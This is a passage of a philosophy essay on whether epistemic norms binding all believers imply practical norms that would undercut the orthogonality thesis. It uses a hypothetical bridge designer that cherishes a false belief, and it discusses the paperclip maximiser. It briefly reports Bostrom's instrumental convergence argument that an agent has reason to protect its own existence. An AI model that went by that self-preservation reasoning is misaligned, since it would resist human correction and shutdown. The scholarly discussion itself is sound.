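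Kelly has another objection, which *does* apply to the designer. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a philosophy course handout, explains it by comparing belief to the heart. The aim of any heart is to pump blood, but a person with a heart doesn't necessarily aim to have one that pumps blood. Someone who wanted to die would still have a heart with that function. Similarly, the designer's belief might aim at truth even though the designer doesn't.

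Willoughby makes much the same point about theories that appeal to what beliefs evolved to do. His body evolved to store fat, but he would rather it didn't, so that function gives him no reason to help it do so. A designer whose makers built its beliefs to track the truth could take the same attitude to its belief about the footbridge. A constitutivist could answer that agents are more closely involved in their beliefs than in their fat, since they form beliefs by considering what is true. That seems right about an agent that is deciding what to believe, but it is less clear that it applies to a belief the agent never reconsiders.

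### Incorrect beliefs and reasons to give them up

These objections leave constitutivists with the more modest claim that the designer's belief is incorrect, which is different from saying that the designer has reason to give it up. Willoughby describes a similar distinction that Barry Maguire and Jack Woods draw between meeting a standard and doing what one ought to do all things considered. Castling early may be correct by the standard of winning at chess, and it remains so even if someone teaching a beginner has good reason to leave it until later.

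A belief is correct if it is true, whether or not the believer's evidence supports it. The photographs could be forgeries, and the bridge could still be standing. Neither the belief's truth nor its support from the evidence depends on what the designer wants, though what the designer has reason to do may depend heavily on what it wants, at least if instrumentalists are right. In the earlier example, the designer values its false belief at 2 and loses 0.59 per bridge by acting on it.

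| Situation | Is the belief correct? | Do the designer's goals favour giving it up? |
|---|---|---|
| It will build three more bridges | No | No: it would save 1.77 and lose 2 |
| It will build four more bridges | No | Yes: it would save 2.36 and lose 2 |
| It builds three more but no longer wants the belief | No | Yes: it would save 1.77 and lose nothing |
| Someone has rebuilt the footbridge exactly as it was | Yes | No: it would lose 2, even if it builds no more bridges |

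The photographs are equally good evidence in the first three rows. An extra bridge or a change of heart affects whether the designer would benefit from believing them, but not whether they show a collapse.

Instrumentalists can accept all the answers about correctness. Willoughby says we can still point out that Idealized Max's beliefs don't follow epistemic norms, as long as we don't suppose that this matters by itself. Willoughby also warns against treating every standard as a source of reasons. I could make up a standard that requires you to hop on one leg right now, but failing to meet it would give you no reason to start hopping.

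Some philosophers think this makes epistemic criticism too weak. According to *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, Stephen Grimm argues that people who call a belief unjustified are usually criticising the believer, perhaps even reproaching them, as well as assessing a performance. Someone who accepts the criticism seems to have a reason to do something about the belief. A chess player moving pieces at random for fun can cheerfully agree that she is playing badly, but it would be odd for the designer to agree just as cheerfully that its belief about the footbridge was false.

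But the oddity may have a simpler explanation. If the designer agreed that the belief was false, it would already have stopped believing that the footbridge was standing. Unlike the chess player with her moves, it can't treat its belief as incorrect and still keep it, so it never faces the question of whether to keep a belief it knows is false. An outside engineer can ask that question, and can consistently answer that the belief is false and that the designer has nothing to gain by losing it. Grimm's point therefore explains why an agent considering whether a claim is true can't ignore the standard of truth, but it doesn't show that the designer has a reason to reconsider whether the footbridge is standing.

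## What the possibility does to the parity argument

The parity challenge depends on the claim that the bridge designer *ought* to believe the photographs, whatever it wants. This is stronger than the claim that its belief about its footbridge is false, which everyone can accept. If there are things an agent ought to believe whatever it wants, there may also be things that every capable agent ought to do or want, and a machine that wants only paperclips might be making a mistake comparable to the designer's.

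### From belief to action

In *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action*, Railton (1997) describes a common view that two people with the same evidence and background beliefs have the same reasons to believe a claim, even if they want different things. Reasons for action seem to vary more. A hungry person has a reason to walk to the bakery that someone who has just eaten lacks. Railton asks whether the common view about belief has a principled basis and whether reasons for action could have a similar one.

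His arguments rely on considerations that David Velleman calls constitutive. *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (Velleman 1996) begins with a difficulty for people who think some reasons for action apply whatever the agent wants. They have to say which features of an action provide these reasons, and then justify demanding that everyone care about those features. It doesn't help to say that rational agents care about acting rationally, which Velleman compares to sending someone to hunt for "the quarry" without saying what the quarry is.

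He suggests looking for an inclination that something must have in order to be an agent. Reasons that depended on this inclination would apply to every agent, and nobody would have to show that agents ought to have it.

Velleman thinks belief already works like this. An engineer can assume for the sake of argument that a cable has snapped, a novelist can imagine it, and an inspector can believe it. All three treat the claim as true in some way, but only the inspector does so with the aim of getting the truth right. This aim need not be conscious, because it may belong to the faculties that form and revise the inspector's belief. Someone who lacks the aim on a subject has no beliefs about it, so reasons for belief about it don't apply to them.

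To find a similar aim for action, Velleman compares two ways of catching a glass. If a child knocks a glass off the table, your hand may shoot out and catch it before you realise what is happening. If an older child calls "catch!" and throws you the glass, you may make the same movement deliberately. Both movements have the goal of saving the glass, but only the deliberate one is an action in the full sense. Velleman concludes that having a goal is not enough to make a movement a full action, and that the reflex lacks conscious control.

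In the deliberate case, you accept that you are going to put out your hand, and you do it partly because you accept this. Velleman attributes this to an inclination to be in conscious control, which holds you back until you know what you are about to do and then gives you an additional motive to do it. He proposes that this kind of control, which he calls autonomy, is the constitutive aim of action, and that considerations count as reasons because they are relevant to it. He describes the proposal as only a sketch.

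### The challenge in numbered steps

Velleman is writing about people, so applying his comparison to AI takes some reconstruction. One version of the parity challenge is:

1. Any agent that is capable across a wide range of tasks has beliefs.
2. Epistemic norms bind anything that has beliefs, whatever its final goals.
3. So epistemic norms bind every capable agent, whatever its final goals.
4. Action resembles belief in the respects that make this so.
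5. So some practical norms probably bind every capable agent as well, whatever its final goals.
6. A sufficiently capable agent will follow the norms that bind it.
7. So some final goals can't be combined with high capability.

The argument needs its last two steps because the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. Even if a paperclip maximiser ought to want something else, it might still be possible to build one. The example of the bridge designer casts doubt on the claim that capable agents follow the norms that bind them. If the norms of belief bind the designer, it breaks one of them, but its other bridges may still be excellent.

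Another argument for the comparison between belief and action doesn't rely on constitutive aims. People who doubt that there are facts about what everyone ought to do often say that such facts would be too strange, because they would apply to people regardless of what they wanted. But a fact that everyone ought to believe the photographs would be strange in the same way, so anyone who accepts it can't consistently raise this objection to universal practical norms. Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument. It removes one reason for doubting that such norms exist, but it doesn't identify any of them or give a reason to think that a capable machine would follow them.

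### Aims that are too weak or too strong

*Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds* (Lindeman 2017) attributes to David Enoch and Kieran Setiya the worry that the starting point of constitutive-aim theories is either too weak to account for all the norms we recognise or so strong that it is itself controversial.

Velleman raises a similar problem for the ancient idea that every action aims at the good. If "good" just means whatever the action aims at, then paperclips are good for a machine that makes them, and the idea rules out nothing. If "good" means something more definite, the idea implies that nobody can knowingly pursue a bad end, but Velleman thinks people can.

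His own proposal avoids treating the constitutive aim as one of the agent's ends, but this makes it too weak for the parity challenge. A paperclip maximiser could have conscious control, knowing exactly what it was about to do and doing it partly for that reason, while it turned a city into paperclips. The aim of truth is much more demanding, because together with clear photographs it settles what to believe about the footbridge. The aim of conscious control doesn't settle whether to repair a bridge or blow it up.

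The proposal may also be too strong, because a capable system might lack the aim. In Velleman's example, the reflex saves the glass just as well as the deliberate catch. If a machine designed bridges by reflex, as people catch falling glasses, it would perform no full actions on his account, but its bridges could still work. A challenger could reply that a project lasting months requires a machine to predict and coordinate its own steps, which might amount to conscious control. That seems plausible, but a machine would need this ability for any long project, whether it was building a hospital or making paperclips.

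Constitutive norms also have to allow for agents that break them. Lindeman quotes Railton's remark that finding that a metal has atomic number 82 shows that it isn't gold, not that it is "defective gold". Similarly, if a movement had to satisfy a norm to count as an action, there could be no bad actions, because a movement that broke the norm wouldn't be an action. Many constitutivists therefore say that an agent has to meet the standard only to some degree. Paul Katsafanas compares a plywood shack with a sturdy stone house. Both count as houses, but the stone one meets the standards for houses better.

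Lindeman objects to the idea that a thing must meet a minimum of goodness to belong to a kind, since terrible coffee is still coffee. Such a minimum also creates a difficulty for the parity challenge. If it is low, a paperclip maximiser can be a poor agent, as the shack is a poor house, and still be extremely good at making paperclips. If it is high enough to exclude the paperclip maximiser, the challenger has to show that whatever falls below it would also be bad at a wide range of tasks, and calling the machine something other than an agent wouldn't show this.

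### Whether one can decline to be an agent

In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), Enoch questions why anyone should care about an aim merely because agents must have it. He imagines a "shmagent", which is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever aim is supposed to make something an agent. A shmagent might happily accept that it is not an agent.

Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, quotes Enoch's comparison with chess. If you find yourself playing chess but have no reason to care about the game, you have no reason to try to checkmate your opponent, even if trying to is part of what makes it chess.

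Constitutivists often reply that nobody can choose to stop being an agent, because choosing is something agents do. Enoch answers that an activity's aim gives you no reason to do anything unless you have a reason to engage in the activity, even if you can't escape it. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that this requirement is too strong, and that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent.

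This exchange matters less for AI than for people. The reply that nobody can opt out of being an agent applies to someone who is already one, but an engineer can ask which machines to build before any of them exist. If she can build a shmagent that designs good bridges, it doesn't matter that an agent couldn't choose to become a shmagent.

Hanson thinks the dispute conflates two ways of escaping a norm. You can escape its jurisdiction, so that it no longer applies to you. A chess player who ought to move her queen but leaves to take a phone call, and never comes back, hasn't broken a rule of good chess. Or the norm may apply to you but lack any authority of its own, so that breaking it doesn't matter. Someone who wears flip-flops to a formal dinner breaks a rule of etiquette, though perhaps nobody should care.

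| Norms of | Can you get outside their jurisdiction? | Do they have authority of their own? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, by leaving the game | No |
| Etiquette | No | No |
| Belief | Yes, by not considering the question | Yes |
| Morality | No | Yes |

Hanson argues only that people can get outside the jurisdiction of the norms of belief, and offers the other entries as plausible. The argument starts with Adam Leite's example of someone at a convention centre who idly notices that everyone coming through a door has a dog. If they never wonder whether the next person will have one, they do nothing wrong by forming no belief about it. If they were curious, failing to form the belief on the same evidence would be a mistake. Believing a contradiction, by contrast, is always a mistake. Hanson thinks the best explanation is that the norms of belief govern the activity of considering a particular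 question, so they apply only to people who are considering it.

On this account, the norm requiring the designer to believe that the footbridge fell wouldn't apply if the designer never considered the matter. But the designer wants to believe that the bridge is standing, and Hanson thinks that forming a belief against the evidence always breaks a norm. It is less clear what this implies for a designer that formed the belief years ago and hasn't thought about it since.

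Hanson concludes that constitutivism suits belief better than morality. People can stop considering whether the next person will have a dog, but they don't seem able to escape moral demands by giving up some activity. This difference weakens the step from belief to action. Hanson accepts that a challenger might restore the comparison by tying moral norms to an activity that agents can't give up. The challenger would then need to show that agency is such an activity and that moral norms come with it.

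### What the designer's goal does to the argument

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can use the designer against the premise that epistemic norms bind every believer whatever its goals. If instrumentalists are right, a designer that wants its false belief and loses nothing by holding it may have no reason to give it up. Parity would then support the orthogonality thesis, because practical norms would also give agents reasons only through their goals, and a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to want anything but paperclips.

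This reply can be no stronger than instrumentalism, and Velleman's account offers a way to resist it. He considers an adult who wants to lose a game of chess to a sensitive eight-year-old. To lose, the adult has to keep playing and pursuing the object of the game, however half-heartedly. Velleman thinks that someone who wants a belief regardless of its truth is in a similar position, because their faculties still aim at the truth while they try to influence the result. The photographs therefore remain a reason for the designer to believe that its footbridge fell, whatever it wants.

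But Velleman doesn't conclude that indifference to the truth of one's beliefs is irrational. He says that evidence for a claim is a reason to believe it, but that we don't necessarily think it is also a reason to *want* to believe it. A challenger who relies on his account can therefore say that the designer's belief goes against its reasons, but can't use those reasons to criticise its goal. Even if action resembled belief exactly, the challenger would have norms for how agents act, and those norms might not rule out wanting paperclips.

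A designer that permanently fixed its credence could escape the norm, but on Velleman's view this would be only because it no longer had a belief about the footbridge.

### Retreating to a general capacity for truth

A challenger might concede that a capable agent can want to be wrong about one bridge, and claim only that every capable agent must be able to track the truth in general. This weaker claim is much more plausible. Suppose a bridge design depends on 200 independent calculations, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A designer that gets each calculation right 99.9% of the time will produce a sound design about 82% of the time, but this falls to about 13% if it gets each one right only 99% of the time.

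The retreat makes the comparison with action less useful to the challenger. The obvious practical counterpart is a general ability to find effective means to one's goals, but Bostrom already counts this as part of intelligence. To threaten the thesis, the challenger must show that capable agents have a general ability to recognise and adopt worthwhile goals. The calculations don't support this, because the designer would need to get the same 200 right even if it wanted good bridges only so that it could spend the fees on paperclips.

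If an agent can be good at forming true beliefs in general and still cherish one false belief, then by parity an agent that is good at forming good goals in general should be able to have one bad goal. That goal could do a great deal of damage if the agent cared about it more than all its others, even though a false belief about a forgotten footbridge may do almost none.

### Wanting a belief as the wrong kind of reason

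Some philosophers would say that the designer's desire is the wrong kind of reason for its belief. Like the practical reason Kelly's agnostic had for acquiring religious faith, it is a reason to bring about the belief, not evidence that the belief is true.

This objection seems right, and it limits what the defender can claim. But it does not count against the designer's capability, since a designer that acquired its belief for the wrong kind of reason might still build excellent bridges.

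A more important question for the parity challenge is what would count as the wrong kind of reason for a *goal*. Intentions provide a close parallel. In Kavka's puzzle, the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but not to drink it. Final goals fit this pattern less easily. The right kind of reason would presumably show that the thing was worth wanting, much as the photographs show that the bridge fell. To say that the paperclip maximiser lacks such a reason, the challenger needs a standard for what is worth wanting that doesn't come from the machine's own goals. But the parity challenge was supposed to give us grounds for believing in that standard.

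### Whether the reply defeats itself

If all epistemic reasons depend on goals, as instrumentalism holds, then so do the reasons to accept the orthogonality thesis. Someone who would rather believe that all intelligent machines are kind might have no reason to accept it, however good the arguments for it are. The challenger can argue that a defender who relies on instrumentalism therefore undermines their own case.

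But a claim can be true even if someone has no reason to believe it. The footbridge fell whether or not the designer has any reason to think so. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser could be possible even if nobody had a reason to believe it was. The objection therefore gives no evidence against the thesis. At most, it shows that the defender can't tell everyone that they ought to accept the thesis regardless of what they want.

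Most people in the debate want to know what AI systems might do, so the arguments give them reasons even if instrumentalism is true. The defender can offer them these arguments without claiming that the arguments would also give the designer a reason.

The challenger can also point out that wanting the truth doesn't determine how you should reason. Call an emerald "grue" if people first see it before 2030 and it is green, or if they first see it later and it is blue. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue. Two people could want the truth equally but disagree about emeralds first seen in 2031. One could expect them to be green, while the other expects them to be grue, and therefore blue. Almost everyone thinks the first expectation is more reasonable, but the difference doesn't seem to come from the two people's goals.

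An instrumentalist about authority can accept this. Evidence can support a claim regardless of anyone's goals, even if a person's reasons to care about that support depend on their goals. The challenger may answer that the defender has now accepted one kind of standard that holds whatever people want, and so has less excuse for rejecting others. That is fair, but this standard concerns how a body of evidence relates to a claim. Its closest practical counterpart might be the relation between a means and an end, such as the fact that a heavier joint makes a collapse less likely. Everyone in the debate already accepts facts of that kind, which don't determine what ends people should have.

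One could go further and say that epistemic norms, like the rules of etiquette, have no authority of their own. Hanson cites Christopher Cowie in connection with this view, but objects that it can't explain the example with the dogs. Someone who wears flip-flops to dinner breaks a rule of etiquette, but the person who never wonders about the next dog doesn't seem to break any rule of belief, even an unimportant one. The view also fails to explain why believing a contradiction is different. These are good objections to using the view to explain when the norms apply, but they don't show that anyone has a reason to follow the norms that apply to them.

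### Relying on goals about one's own mind

Another weakness of the defender's example is that the orthogonality thesis may not cover it. The designer's goal is about its own mind, and careful statements of the thesis make exceptions for some goals of this kind. Armstrong's version, for example, makes an exception for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

This is awkward but not contradictory, because the challenger claimed that epistemic norms bind *every* capable agent, and one possible exception refutes that, whether or not the orthogonality thesis covers it. But the challenger can narrow the claim to agents whose goals concern only the world outside their own minds. The designer would then be irrelevant, and the claim would still cover most of the agents that people worry about, including the paperclip maximiser.

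A defender could also offer a paperclip maximiser as an exception, since it has no use for the fact that Russell was left-handed, even if it has no goals about its own beliefs. This exception is weaker because the maximiser loses almost nothing by believing the evidence about Russell, and only an agent that wants to avoid the truth has a goal that following the evidence would frustrate. On Hanson's account, the maximiser could also avoid breaking any norm by not considering the question.

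However, the narrower claim has a simpler explanation. Agents with goals about the outside world nearly always do better with accurate beliefs, so instrumentalists can agree that nearly all such agents have reason to follow the evidence. The practical counterpart would be actions that nearly all such agents have reason to take, whatever their final goals. Bostrom argues that there are some, because certain instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, an agent can usually do more for its goals if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to protect itself even if it places no value on its own survival.

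Bostrom accepts both this thesis and the orthogonality thesis, which are compatible. A machine that wants paperclips and a machine that wants to cure diseases may both have reason to protect their power supplies and learn how their factories work. Parity on these terms would give the challenger practical norms that apply to nearly every capable agent but don't restrict what any of them ultimately wants.

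### A defence that needs no epistemic norm

The defender may not need the designer. Even if every capable agent has to track the truth in most matters, this could be a fact about how agents succeed, without implying that they *ought* to track it. A bridge has to be strong enough to carry its traffic, or it will fall down, but nobody thinks a norm binds the bridge. Similarly, an agent that gets most of its calculations wrong will produce bad designs, whether or not it has any reason to care.

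This defence avoids the dispute about epistemic norms. The challenger may be right that all believers ought to follow the evidence, but capable agents mostly follow it because agents that didn't would fail at too many tasks. A parallel argument about goals would have to show that agents with bad final goals would also fail at too many tasks, even when they had good reason to do those tasks well. That is a claim about how minds work, and the comparison with epistemic norms doesn't support it.

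We can measure how often a designer's bridges stand up or its forecasts come true without saying that the designer ought to do better. The challenger could object that "capable" is a normative word because it means being good at something, but here it need only describe that record. Clients may prefer a designer with a better record, but their preference doesn't by itself give the designer a reason to share it.

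Bostrom's version of the thesis is compatible with this defence, because he allows that a system can be very powerful without being fully rational. He also explains how the thesis could still be true if David Hume was wrong and some beliefs could motivate people without desire. A strong enough standing desire might override such a belief, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire it.

Bostrom adds that a powerful system might be so alien that it had nothing clearly corresponding to human beliefs and desires. This would undermine even the premise that every capable agent has beliefs. If such a system used its internal states to predict which bridges would fall, those states would have to be accurate enough to do so, whether or not they had the constitutive aim of belief and so came under its norms.

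Häggström allows an exception if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and be moved by, and a challenger could still appeal to it. But even if the designer has a duty to believe its photographs, that doesn't show that such truths exist or that discovering them would change what a machine wants.

The defence makes the thesis depend on how much accuracy capability requires, so the defender has to accept that some goals, such as wanting to be wrong about nearly everything, are incompatible with high capability. The defence also doesn't establish what an AI ought to want. Even if a philosopher proved that a paperclip maximiser ought to want something better, the machine might understand and accept the proof but still go on making paperclips.
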